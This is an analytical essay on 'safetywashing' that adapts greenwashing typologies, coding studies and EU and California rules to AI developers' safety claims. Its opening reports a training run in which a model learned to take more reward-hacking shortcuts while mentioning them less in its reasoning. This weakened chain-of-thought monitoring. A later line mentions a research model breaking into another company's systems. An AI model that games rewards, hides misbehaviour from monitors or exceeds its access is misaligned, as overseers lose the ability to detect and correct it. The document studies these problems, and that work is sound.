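Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. One kind is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For example, a model might alter a test so that its faulty program passes.

In October 2026, Google disclosed what happened when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The evidence came from a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to Google's report, as quoted by Cheng, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

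A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and this one seems to have learned to write about them less. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions in the other run, but not that it caused the rise in shortcuts, because a model may discover more shortcuts during training anyway.

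If Google had published only the first figure, it might have written something like this invented claim:

> We penalised the model for taking shortcuts, and talk of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%.

The number would have been accurate, but most readers would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating less. Reporting it would have been causal misrepresentation, because the penalty changed what the model wrote without reducing its cheating.

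Even the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned probably fell by much less than 61%. If it took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 in the same number of tasks at the end, the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to features associated with hacking, not to confirmed cases, but it shows that counting words reveals little about behaviour.

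Google published all of these figures, including the ones that made the penalty look bad, so this is disclosure, not greenwashing. Dragan and Popa used the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The figures also matter for a more common claim, that a developer monitors its models' reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning and caught every mention of a shortcut would have missed about one in nine shortcuts at the start of this run and more than one in three at the end, yet the claim would have been true at both points. To judge what the monitoring achieves, a reader needs to know how often the model misbehaves without mentioning it in its reasoning. The developer can estimate this only by also checking the model's actions.

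### Is a sincere failure greenwashing?

Google's penalty was an accident, and many safety measures fail even though people tried hard to make them work. Critics of the Type II category can fairly object that such failures are ordinary errors. Nobody accuses a doctor of "healthwashing" when a treatment fails, and developers who expect a similar accusation whenever an experiment fails may stop trying new safety measures or stop publishing the results.

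Research on companies supports the factual part of this objection. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures failed to match practice to policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the mismatch was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. The study concerns policy-practice decoupling, but measures that miss their aim seem at least as likely to have innocent causes, since the company has made the effort to carry them out.

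The usual reply is that the audience ends up with the same false belief whether the developer was lying or mistaken. *The Means and End of Greenwash* (Lyon and Montgomery, 2015) defines greenwash by the overly positive beliefs it creates, much as TerraChoice does. A hospital that buys an AI system because it trusts an ineffective safeguard faces the same danger in both cases.

Both sides can be right if the classifier judges what a developer says about a measure rather than the measure itself. A developer that announces "we are trying this filter and do not yet know whether it works" has not misled anyone if the filter fails. But if it announces "this filter prevents misuse", it has given people more confidence than its evidence supports, even if it believes the claim. Under this rule, developers can experiment freely if they are open about how much they know.

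Intent still matters for blame. Accountancy Europe's *Types of greenwashing* (2026) places misstatements on a continuum from negligence through recklessness (disregard for the truth) to fraud, and argues that each has different ethical and legal consequences. Accusers can also be wrong, and *Greenwashing Revisited* (Seele and Gatti, 2017) criticizes definitions of greenwashing for leaving no room for unjust allegations and for putting too much weight on the intention to mislead.

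A claim can move along that continuum without a change in wording. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist. If a developer releasing such a model had promised that reading its reasoning would reliably expose misbehaviour, the promise would have been an honest mistake, or at worst negligent. Repeating it after seeing the benchmark results, without new evidence that the monitoring worked, would be reckless.

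## Classification schemes already proposed for AI

Several researchers have adapted greenwashing categories to AI. Most focused on ethics or exaggerated capability, so their schemes only partly cover safety claims, and none of the researchers tested their scheme on a sample of developers' safety claims.

### Machinewashing

Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, define machinewashing as a strategy of misleading people about ethical AI through communication, action or both. They built their types by analogy. They collected forms of misleading behaviour from official guidance on green claims, from lists by Greenpeace, Futerra and TerraChoice, and from academic work, and looked for an AI example of each. They then added types that they thought only AI made possible. The result is 19 types in six groups:

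| How it misleads | Types taken from greenwashing | Types specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | Vague claims; inaccurate claims; jargon; meaningless or irrelevant claims; exaggeration | |
| **Visuals** | Misleading images, seals and certificates | |
| **Omission** | Claims without evidence; selective disclosure; incomplete comparisons; masking important information | |
| **AI itself** | | Imitating humans; biased real-time information; undisclosed code; hidden changes of use; obscuring responsibility |
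| **Symbolic action** | Gaps between policy and practice | Using ethics as a tool for corporate ends |
| **Lobbying** | Lobbying lawmakers | Funding research that favours the company |

The word "strategy" makes this definition narrower than TerraChoice's, and Seele and Schultz describe machinewashing as a deliberate practice. Seele had earlier co-written the paper that criticised definitions of greenwashing for putting too much weight on intention. A company's published statements alone rarely show that it had a strategy, so the types are easier to apply than the definition.

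The examples show how much the types overlap. IBM's Watson appears under three of them. Its slogan, "IBM Watson is helping doctors outthink cancer, one patient at a time", illustrates inaccurate claims. A critic's complaint that IBM offered no credible data illustrates claims without evidence, and an IBM vice-president's belief that Watson was ahead of the competition illustrates incomplete comparisons. The environmental example of an inaccurate claim is tissue paper whose makers give no evidence of its recycled content. TerraChoice classified such products under "no proof" because the claims might be true.

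Some of the other examples have little to do with safety. As an example of exaggeration, Seele and Schultz quote a 2016 prediction by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that AI could probably automate, either then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. That was a forecast about capability, and it looks much less exaggerated now.

The gap between policy and practice is the type that best suits safety claims. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. An outsider can compare the rule with the score without knowing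 anyone's motives, but would still need to check whether the framework made an exception for coding models.

Applying the scheme to safety also means changing its vocabulary. Seele and Schultz's examples of vague claims include "ethical AI", "fair AI" and "trustworthy AI". But Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing visions of ethical AI*, found "ethics" or a related word in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024, the peak year for both terms, the articles mentioned safety 687 times and ethics seven times. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI had tagged "ethics and safety", seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

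The category of vague claims fits "safe AI" just as well as "ethical AI", but a search for the listed phrases would miss most of what OpenAI publishes about safety. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant ethics washing, but their word counts do not establish that OpenAI misled anyone, since a company may write about safety because its staff work on it.

Seele and Schultz acknowledged that research on machinewashing was largely conceptual, and suggested developing a scale to measure how people perceive it. A follow-up paper, *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024), instead reviewed the literature and sorted it into five themes: ethicswashing, ethics bashing (dismissing ethics altogether), policymaking and regulation, watchdogs, and academia. These themes are research topics, so they do not help classify a company's statement.

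### Which differences from greenwashing still hold

Seele and Schultz treated machinewashing as more than a digital version of greenwashing and listed seven differences. Two concern the technology's spread. AI disrupted society quickly, whereas greenwashing developed around slower changes, and AI has so many uses that companies have more to mislead people about. Both differences still hold in 2026.

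The claim that AI lacks watchdogs is now the most outdated. In 2022, Seele and Schultz could name only a few, such as AlgorithmWatch. The Future of Life Institute now grades nine companies, and the Midas Project, for which Gallagher writes, tracks changes to their safety policies on its Watchtower dashboard. California and New York require frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

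These watchdogs still depend heavily on the companies. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Gallagher argues that the state laws let developers write their own standards and check their own compliance, and that California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to deter them. Gallagher also argues that independent auditors would not be enough if the rules they checked had no substance. Accounting offers a different model, in which a separate body writes the standards under a regulator's supervision.

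Gallagher's main example is Anthropic. Just before California's law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. Gallagher says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic would probably pass an audit against it. None of the seven sins covers this practice, which resembles what the philosopher Luciano Floridi called "digital ethics shopping" in 2019, meaning choosing or revising principles to justify what an organisation already does.

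A company may have an innocent reason to keep a legal document short, because it can be penalised for breaking any commitment in it. Anthropic would mislead readers if it cited compliance with its short legal document as evidence that it had kept the stricter promises in its longer document.

Seele and Schultz were mainly concerned about secret code, and thought that outsiders might be unable to assess an AI system without the company's cooperation. Anyone can now download and test an open-weight model, but it is still opaque because its weights are an enormous set of numbers that do not explain its behaviour.

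AI problems are also still less visible than an oil spill, although some have become more concrete. When an OpenAI research model broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the public had to learn what happened from written reports. Automated decisions also still make it hard to tell who is responsible for harm. De and colleagues found the same uncertainty when developers describe safety as a shared responsibility.

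The remaining difference is that software, unlike a can of shaving gel, can change after release. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had also run further safety tests, and that the update had passed them.

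Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. If so, Seele and Schultz's "hidden change of use" nearly fits, but the change was in the model behind the name, not in what people used Deep Think for. A classifier for AI claims needs a type for this, since a safety result can be accurate for one version and provide little evidence about the next.

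### AI washing

Elsayed's *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) also starts from greenwashing and combines it with research on information systems. The paper is conceptual, and its types come from the literature rather than from a sample of companies' statements. The last column of the table below separates claims about capability from those that bear on safety.

| Type | AI example | Environmental counterpart | Mainly about |
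|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious AI claims** | Calling a rules-based workflow "AI-powered" | "100% eco-friendly" with no certificate | Capability |
| **Overstated autonomy or capability** | Advertising a service that relies on people as fully autonomous | Calling a hybrid car "zero-emissions" | Capability |
| **Vague or misleading terminology** | "Smart" or "intelligent" with no technical detail | "Green" or "natural" with no criteria | Capability |
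| **Symbolic implementation** | Adding a basic model that does not change the outcome | A small "recycled" label on a product whose manufacture still pollutes | Capability |
| **Omitted limitations** | Hiding manual review or bias from training data | Hiding emissions from earlier in the supply chain | Both |
| **Ethics/trustwashing** | An AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits | A sustainability pledge that changes nothing | Safety and ethics |

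Even the category "omitted limitations" is only partly about safety. A company makes its product look safer by hiding biases in the training data, but makes it look more capable by hiding the human reviewers. Customers who learned about the reviewers might trust the AI less but the service more.

"Ethics/trustwashing" covers safety claims, but the leading developers would usually pass the test implied by the example, because they have safety policies and people to oversee them. Critics more often question whether those arrangements reduce risk, which is a means-ends problem that checking for a board would miss.

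The paper's scheme also assumes that companies want to appear to use more AI than they do. A company trying to reassure people may want to appear to use less, and the consumer study *AI-washing* (2025) includes firms that understate their use of AI.

Other researchers have used real material to study AI washing. Strunk, Nissen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conceptualizing AI Washing*, drew on regulatory documents and media reports to define the concept. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) tested a yes-or-no label on a dataset covering 4,892 companies, with Chinese securities enforcement records as a check:

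1. An automated rule picked out 21,847 cases, each covering one company in one quarter. In these cases the company mentioned AI more often than at least three-quarters of its industry, but its AI investment was in the bottom quarter.
2. Six experts, including two former enforcement officers, reviewed 6,000 of these cases and 2,000 others for comparison.
3. The researchers measured how far the experts agreed on whether each case was AI washing. The result was a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

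The agreement is strong, but the experts may have had an easier task than someone reading ordinary company statements, because the rule selected cases with a large gap between talk and investment. The dataset also sorts cases by the company's motive, not by how its words mislead. Applying the method to safety claims would require figures on what developers spend on safety, which they seldom publish.

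### Safetywashing in forum writing

The forum writers were concerned with safety itself but made less effort to build a typology. The 2022 post *Safetywashing* opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. It says Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The author traced this claim to a book that seemed unfriendly to Chevron, and confirmed only that the preserve and the advertisements existed.

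Chevron's advertising, as described, is a good example of what Greenpeace called ad bluster. The post's AI example, a start-up's "safest path to general intelligence", is closer to the "lesser of two evils" category, because it compares ways of building a powerful technology without addressing whether anyone should build it.

In January 2023 a discussion on another forum produced a short list of tactics. According to the list, a company might:

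- choose an approach to safety that is convenient for it and concentrate on that;
- use "safety" to mean other things the public wants, such as a model that is not biased or hateful;
- start a safety team and feature it in the media, but give it little power;
- promote the idea that concerns about AI safety are crazy.

Nobody had tested the list on companies' statements, and its author presented it as incomplete. The third tactic fits the later dispute over OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company announced six months after the list appeared.

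One commenter objected to the second tactic, arguing that a developer who wants future models to be harmless has good reason to make today's models less biased. The commenter also thought greenwashing was easier to identify, because people can measure a company's emissions but do not know the correct approach to AI safety. Critics could therefore, in the commenter's view, use the word "safety-washing" against anyone who preferred a different approach. The list's author accepted this point but doubted that the right approach to climate or humane farming was as clear as the commenter implied.

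The author distinguished three developers who work on bias. One hopes to learn how to control more dangerous models, another thinks bias is important in itself, and the third finds catastrophic risk too hard and chooses an easier problem to call "safety". The commenter added a researcher who has studied the arguments for extinction risk, finds them weak, and works on nearer dangers instead. All four could truthfully write "we work on AI safety", so an outsider could not tell their motives from that sentence. The author suggested "existential safety" as a more specific term, which the commenter welcomed and which would make the sentence clearer whatever the motive.

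Another commenter cited the Fair Trade movement as a warning, because large companies' involvement seemed to have weakened its standards and led to more weak certificates. If the same happened in AI, false labels would become a more important category.

### The Safety Washing Index

*Safety Washing*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, uses the term differently, to mean that current evaluation methods systematically overestimate how safe language models are. Part of the gap between test results and real behaviour comes from ordinary distribution shift, meaning that the situations in which a model is used differ from those in the tests. The paper uses a probabilistic framework to separate this from structural decoupling, a deeper break between apparent and actual safety.

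The paper sorts the causes of overestimation into five mechanisms and combines them in a Safety Washing Index, a rubric for auditors with several criteria and four formal design requirements. The evidence for the mechanisms comes from other researchers' published results, not from a sample of company statements.

The index therefore classifies gaps in evaluation. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of harmful requests in a test, and says that the test did not cover long conversations. If the model often complies with such requests in long conversations, the test overestimates its safety, even though the developer disclosed the limitation. Conversely, a company can exaggerate the result of a sound test in a press release. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* also starts with the tests, focusing on benchmarks that track capability.

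Any single index can also hide differences between risks. A hypothetical model that scores 9 out of 10 for resisting misuse and 3 for staying within its instructions has the same average as one that scores 6 for both, but a company giving a model access to its servers would much prefer the second. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and the public evidence on ten models, and recommends reporting capability, robustness of behaviour and disclosure about governance separately rather than as one safety score.

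### A scheme made for safety claims

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) comes closest to classifying developers' safety claims, though its scheme does not derive from greenwashing typologies. It sorts claims by subject into nine types: scope, threat model, capability, threshold, safeguards, residual risk, governance, transparency and monitoring. One paragraph can contain several types of claim.

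An auditor then scores the claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, such as how the developer tested the capability and what happens if the model crosses a threshold. The category weights add up to 100, with the most weight on safeguards and the risk that remains after them. The auditor reports confidence in the evidence separately, because a well-organised document can still rely on tests that no outsider can inspect.

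Samadi demonstrates the method on one passage, OpenAI's promise to publish information about its Preparedness Framework tests when it makes a major deployment. The passage scores 3 for scope, because OpenAI partly decides for itself what counts as major. It scores only 2 for its threat model, although other parts of the framework describe threats in more detail. The score therefore depends on how much of a document the auditor treats as the claim, much as TerraChoice's results depended on whether it counted a product's website.

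This rubric should be good at detecting missing evidence and vague wording. It is less suited to detecting irrelevance, because none of the eight categories covers whether the law requires a practice or rivals do the same. A developer could present a legal duty as a distinctive virtue and still score highly by documenting it thoroughly.

### Comparison with the seven sins

The type names do not reliably show which sins each adapted scheme keeps. Seele and Schultz use "meaningless or irrelevant claims" for a company that stresses a trivial good deed while the rest of its business does harm. TerraChoice's sin of irrelevance fits better under their "selective disclosure", where the environmental example is a company that presents a forced change as voluntary. Elsayed's "fictitious AI claims" is a kind of fibbing, but its environmental counterpart, an uncertified "100% eco-friendly" product,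 would count as vague or unproven.

Neither scheme has a type for the lesser of two evils. This is a serious omission for safety claims, because the argument that a careful company should build frontier AI depends on comparing it with the companies that would otherwise take its place.

| Scheme | Sins it keeps | Sins it drops | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machinewashing** (Seele and Schultz) | Hidden trade-off, no proof, vagueness, irrelevance, fibbing, false labels | Lesser of two evils | Jargon, exaggeration, incomplete comparisons, misleading through AI itself, symbolic action, lobbying |
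| **AI washing** (Elsayed) | Vagueness; fibbing about the use of AI; hidden trade-off, as omitted limitations | No proof, irrelevance, lesser of two evils, false labels | Overstated capability, token uses of AI, ethics pledges without governance |
| **Safetywashing** (forum writing) | Vagueness, as loose use of "safety"; hidden trade-off, as a convenient approach; lesser of two evils, in the start-up example | No proof, irrelevance, fibbing, false labels | Safety teams without power, dismissing safety concerns as crazy |
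| **Safety Washing Index** | None, because it does not classify statements | All seven | Five mechanisms by which evaluations overestimate safety |

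## Whether different judges sort a claim the same way

The researchers who adapted greenwashing categories to AI did not check whether two people would put the same safety claim in the same category. Researchers who studied green advertising came closer to testing this because they usually had several judges, who disagreed a good deal about what was wrong with a claim. Regulators have the same problem, which the European Union and California have handled in very different ways.

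### The 1993 grid

In 1993 Carlson, Grove and Kangun published a grid that sorts every environmental claim twice, by its subject and by its fault. The subjects carry over to AI without much trouble:

| Subject | What the claim is about | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| **Product** | An attribute of the product | "This model resists prompt injection" |
| **Process** | How the company makes or disposes of things | "We remove weapons research from our training data" |
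| **Image** | The company's link to a popular cause | "We fund AI safety courses in schools" |
| **Environmental fact** | The state of the environment at large | "Advanced AI could be misused by terrorists" |
| **Combination** | More than one of these | "We fund safety courses, and our model resists prompt injection" |

The process category is useful for AI because many safety claims are about training and testing, which do not belong wholly to either the company or one model.

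A judge can classify a claim's fault as vagueness, falsehood, or missing information that people need to assess the claim. A fourth category covers claims with more than one of these faults, and a claim with none is acceptable.

*Deception in Environmental Advertising* (Stokes, 2009), a master's thesis, reports some of the results. Five expert judges sorted claims from advertisements from 1989 and 1990. Image claims made up 38% of the total, with 31 misleading and 16 acceptable, which implies about 124 claims altogether, or an average of only five for each of the grid's 25 cells. The sample is large enough to support the main finding, that product and image claims were the most likely to mislead, but too small to show much about rarer cases, such as a false claim about a process.

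Statements of environmental fact were the least likely to mislead, but advertisers seldom used them. Carlson and colleagues thought this was because the facts often make the company look bad. AI developers publish unflattering facts about their technology fairly often, so more AI claims would probably fall into this category.

The grid's combination categories let a judge record that a claim has several faults, whereas TerraChoice's analysts in 2007 apparently had to choose a single sin even when two would fit. But two judges who both write "combination" may have different faults in mind, so their matching labels can overstate how much they agree.

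### Experts against non-experts

Kangun, Carlson and Grove had already tried out the fault categories in 1991, with two small panels. The experts were three doctoral candidates in environmental systems engineering, and the non-experts were three academics from unrelated fields. Stokes reports how the panels classified the misleading claims in the same advertisements:

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
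| Vague or ambiguous | 51% | 70% |
| Omission | 48% | 18% |
| False | 1% | 12% |
| Advertisements with a misleading claim | 37% | 49% |

If both panels classified the same claims, they must have disagreed about at least 30% of them to produce such different totals.

The researchers concluded that experts' knowledge lets them make finer distinctions. Stokes also takes the experts' 1% for false claims as a sign that they were better at identifying deception, but the percentages alone do not show which panel was right.

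A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that people can only spot an omission if they know what is missing. Suppose a developer writes that its model "blocks 99% of attacks". A security researcher will notice that the developer has not said how many attempts each attacker had. Someone new to the subject may notice only that "attacks" could mean many things. The researcher would classify the claim as an omission and the newcomer would classify it as vague, though both have found a real problem. Anyone testing these categories on AI claims should therefore report what the judges knew about AI.

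Matthes says that 58% of the advertisements in the 1991 study had at least one misleading claim, which matches neither panel's figure. This may count every advertisement that either panel flagged. If so, both panels flagged 28% of the advertisements, the experts alone flagged 9%, and the non-experts alone flagged 21%. The panels would then have agreed on fewer than half of the advertisements that at least one panel flagged.

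### A high score for agreement

Sabre (2014), in *Green advertising in Argentina*, published a proper measure of agreement for a scheme partly derived from the 1993 grid. Sabre's team looked at 2,056 television advertisements and found 172 that used the environment in some way. Three judges each coded a share of them, and the team then analysed 26 again to see whether the answers matched. Sabre used Scott's pi, which corrects for lucky matches:

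> Scott's pi = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average over 50 variables was 0.80, and the score for the type of claim was 0.78. Agreement was perfect on words related to the environment and lowest, at 0.58, on the advertiser's target age group.

The 0.78 rests on very little evidence. In 93.6% of the 172 advertisements, nature was only a backdrop. At that rate, only one or two of the 26 rechecked advertisements would belong to any other type. If one coder put two advertisements outside the backdrop category, the other put three, and they disagreed about only one of the 26, the score would be 0.78. So the test shows that people can recognise a backdrop, but hardly tests whether they can tell the other types apart. It also concerns only the subject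 of a claim, while the 1991 panels differed over its fault.

A scheme can also lead judges to agree on bad classifications. A checklist from the Climate Social Science Network counts a claim as greenwashing if its scientific jargon makes it hard for people to understand. Two readers would probably agree that most system cards contain such jargon and, under this rule, classify them as greenwashing, even though much of the technical detail is there because critics asked for it.

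### Why one study found 37% and another 95%

Segev, Fernandes and Hong repeated the 1993 study with 433 advertisements from 18 magazines published in 2009 and 2010. This time most of the claims were acceptable, and about 37% were deceptive (Fernandes, 2022, *Educating Consumers to Fight Deception in Green Advertising*). TerraChoice's 2010 survey, by contrast, found at least one sin on over 95% of products.

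Part of the difference comes from the unit of counting. TerraChoice failed a product if any of its claims was at fault, and the average product carried 2.3 claims. If each claim had a 37% chance of being deceptive, the share that Segev and colleagues found, and claims were independent of each other, about 65% of products with 2.3 claims would fail. That is about 30 points below TerraChoice's 95%, and the gap would be wider if bad claims tend to appear on the same products. For 95% of products to fail under the same assumption of independence, about three-quarters of all claims would have to be at fault, twice the share in Segev's sample.

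The categories probably explain much of the rest. TerraChoice found no proof on 70.1% of products in 2010, and the 1993 grid has no category for missing proof. If a magazine advertisement says "30% recycled content" and gives no source, one judge could mark it acceptable because it is specific. Another could call it an omission, since that category covers missing information that people need to assess whether a claim is true. TerraChoice would have counted it as a sin. The word "acceptable" may also matter, because a judge with that option considers whether a claim is good enough, while an analyst with a list of seven sins looks for one that fits.

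The samples also differ. Segev and colleagues studied magazine advertisements, which have more room for explanation than a bottle, while TerraChoice studied home and family products in shops. Yet *It's not easy being green…Or is it?* (Baum, 2010) found some form of greenwashing in 75% of 247 magazine advertisements from the United States and Britain.

| Study | Material | Unit counted | Share at fault |
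|---|---|---|---|
| Kangun and colleagues, experts | Advertisements, 1989–1990 | Advertisement | 37% |
| Segev and colleagues | Magazine advertisements, 2009–2010 | Claim | About 37% |
| Baum | US and UK magazine advertisements | Advertisement | 75% |
| TerraChoice | Household products, 2010 | Product | Over 95% |

The two figures of 37% should not be compared, because one is a share of advertisements and the other a share of claims.

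Fernandes attributes the better results in the replication to the Federal Trade Commission's guidance. That is plausible, because the commission first issued its green marketing guides in 1992, after the advertisements in the original study had appeared. Matthes cites other research in which deceptive green advertising became less common over time. But the replication had different judges, and more lenient judges would produce the same improvement. TerraChoice's figure for hidden trade-offs, for instance, fell sharply in one year after it changed how it applied the definition. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the new judges some of the old advertisements without telling them the dates.

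### The European Union's specific bans

A regulator needs people to agree about a category even more than a researcher does, because companies will challenge the result in court. The EU's answer was to ban particular practices. Its Directive 2024/825 changes the general law on unfair commercial practices towards consumers, and has applied since 27 September 2026. Several of the new rules closely resemble TerraChoice's sins:

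| Sin | EU rule |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | No generic claims such as "eco-friendly", unless the seller can show recognised excellent environmental performance |
| Worshiping false labels | No sustainability labels unless they come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme |
| Hidden trade-off (in part) | No claims about a whole product or business that are true only of a part |
| Irrelevance (in part) | No presenting what the law requires of every product in the category as a special feature |
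| No proof (for promises) | Claims about future performance need public, verifiable commitments and a detailed plan, which an independent expert checks regularly |
| Fibbing | Older rules against false information already cover this |
| Lesser of two evils | No specific rule |

The first four are outright bans, so an authority does not have to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone or that any shopper changed their mind. The rule on promises is weaker, because the authority must also show that the claim was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

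Lawmakers mostly kept the part of each sin that an official can check. For example, TerraChoice told manufacturers not to boast about anything that most of their competitors also do, which would require an official to decide how many count as "most". Under the EU's rule on legal duties, the official only has to check whether the law requires it of every product in the category. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a seller who advertises the absence of a substance that the law already forbids, which describes CFC-free shaving gel almost exactly.

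The directive's bans leave out more of the hidden trade-off. A company may not say that a product is made of recycled material when only the packaging is, and the directive treats the bare phrase "energy efficient" as a generic claim. But a printer maker could still advertise a specific, accurate figure for the whole printer's electricity use without mentioning hazardous materials. To ban that as well, lawmakers would have had to say which other issues matter enough to mention, and judges would probably have disagreed about those issues.

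The EU exempts a generic claim from its ban if the seller explains it clearly and prominently in the same place, such as on the same package or in the same advertisement, whereas TerraChoice accepted a web address. The EU's rule is easier to apply consistently because an official only has to check the package or advertisement itself, though a small label may not have room for a proper explanation.

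Most of these rules cover only environmental claims, or labels about environmental and social characteristics. The ban on advertising legal duties as special features is not worded so narrowly. It could therefore apply to a company that sells a chatbot to European consumers and promotes it as special for doing what EU law requires of every such chatbot, although a court would have to confirm that reading.

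A lawmaker writing the same set of bans for AI safety could copy the one on legal duties almost word for word, but the ban on generic claims would be much harder to copy. In environmental law, a seller can show excellent performance by pointing to the EU Ecolabel or a similar official scheme. AI has no official scheme for showing that a model's safety is excellent, so if the word "safe" were banned, developers' only option would be to explain what they mean by it, which might be a good thing.

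As of early December 2026, the rules have applied for only about ten weeks, so authorities and courts have had little time to show how they will interpret the harder terms.

### California's broad ban

California took the opposite approach in SB 53. The law forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, but it does not list kinds of misleading statement. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

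The law covers faults that the EU's list would miss. A developer could break it with a true statement that leaves out a dangerous test result, however the statement is worded. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. The law would not normally cover a misleading claim about how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager.

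The exception requires a developer to be both acting in good faith and reasonable. An executive who sincerely believes that a model cannot help build a weapon, but has not looked at the test results, may be acting in good faith but unreasonably. A developer that relied on a careful test that later proved inadequate has a much better defence.

Two honest lawyers could easily disagree about whether a statement was misleading, material or reasonable. Only the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties, so the first decisions will matter a great deal. The dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex could have been an early test, but the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and OpenAI says it complied.

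### Does greenwashing need an accusation?

Seele and Gatti put the disagreement between judges into the definition itself. They argue that greenwashing is in the eye of the beholder and exists only when somebody outside the company makes an accusation. Gatti, Conti and Seele (2025), in *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends*, shorten this to "no accusation, no greenwashing" and describe four cases:

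| | Misleading message | Accurate message |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody accuses the company** | Genuine greenwashing | False greenwashing |
| **Nobody does** | Potential greenwashing | No greenwashing |

The table usefully includes a box for unfair accusations, which none of the seven sins covers. It also separates whether an accusation exists, which anyone can check, from the harder question of whether the message misleads. Two people could agree that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute belongs in the top row but disagree about the column.

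However, if greenwashing requires an accusation, a lie that nobody notices is only "potential" greenwashing, and a company could improve its record by avoiding attention. Accusations are also a poor guide to how many claims mislead. Stokes showed undergraduates an advertisement that broke all of the Federal Trade Commission's rules on environmental claims, and a similar honest one. The students did not recognise the misleading advertisement as deceptive, and those who cared more about the environment were worse at spotting the deception. In AI, watchdogs closely read what OpenAI and Anthropic publish, while a small developer could make the same claims for years without a complaint. It seems better to treat an accusation as a reason to examine a claim than as part of what makes it misleading.

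### What false accusations cost

Gatti and colleagues argue that a false accusation damages a company's legitimacy as much as a true one, because the public usually sides with the critics. Their example is the banana company Chiquita. Critics in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden dismissed its announcements about using less pesticide as empty rhetoric. Other researchers replied that some of the criticism was unrealistic, such as expecting a large company to stop using pesticides within weeks.

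Their other example is weaker evidence that a false charge of greenwashing can be expensive. In December 2004 a member of the activist group The Yes Men posed as a Dow Chemical spokesman on BBC World and announced that the company would spend $12 billion on matters including medical care and cleaning up after the Bhopal disaster. Dow's shares fell 4.24% in 23 minutes in Frankfurt, which took about $2 billion off its value. But investors were reacting to a false promise of enormous spending, not to a charge of greenwashing.

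A less visible harm is that companies may stop talking about their environmental work. Climate Communications describes "greenhushing", in which firms cut back their environmental marketing, in some cases because they fear an accusation. It cites a survey of 1,220 companies with net zero targets by the consultancy South Pole, in which one in four did not plan to publicise their progress. The figure does not show how many of them feared critics, and some may have had little progress to report.

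The same thing could happen with AI safety, and it would hurt the people who classify claims the most. Moonshot voluntarily published the hacking score of its unfiltered model, and Google voluntarily revealed that its penalty had taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts. If critics respond to such disclosures with accusations of safetywashing, other developers will have a reason to publish slogans without figures. Disclosure laws limit the damage because they prevent large developers in California from staying completely silent, but they do not require the most interesting comparisons.

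### How much intent should matter

Gatti and colleagues hold that genuine greenwashing is always intentional. Accountancy Europe treats intent as a matter of degree, on a scale from negligence to fraud. Negligence includes stock phrases used without evidence and honest attempts to simplify something complicated. Recklessness, in the middle of the scale, is the difficult category. A company that knows about a gap in its information and wrongly concludes that the gap is unimportant has behaved quite differently from one that leaves the information out because it looks bad.

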